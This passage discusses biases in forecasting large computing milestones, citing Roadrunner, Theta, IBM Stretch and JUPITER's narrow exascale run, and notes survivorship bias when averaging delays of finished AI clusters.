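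People also remember exascale partly because it was late. IBM's Roadrunner passed a petaflop/s one list earlier than the trend predicted, and Theta reached Argonne ahead of schedule, but neither became a standard example in forecasting. A fair sample of large computing milestones would include them and would have a lower average ratio. It should also compare promised speed with delivered speed. In their history of the DOE's computers, Messina and Lee recall that IBM's Stretch, from 1961, reached only half of its performance goals, which a table of dates would not show.

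Small differences in speed can also produce large differences in dates. *SC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) reports that JUPITER's exascale run reached 1,000,184 teraflop/s, less than 0.02 percent above the threshold. A slightly slower run would have delayed its arrival by at least six months, to the next TOP500 list, without changing how much computing its users had.

Selection works in the opposite direction for AI clusters. A project that is never built has no completion date from which to calculate a slip ratio, so an average of finished sites leaves out the worst outcomes.
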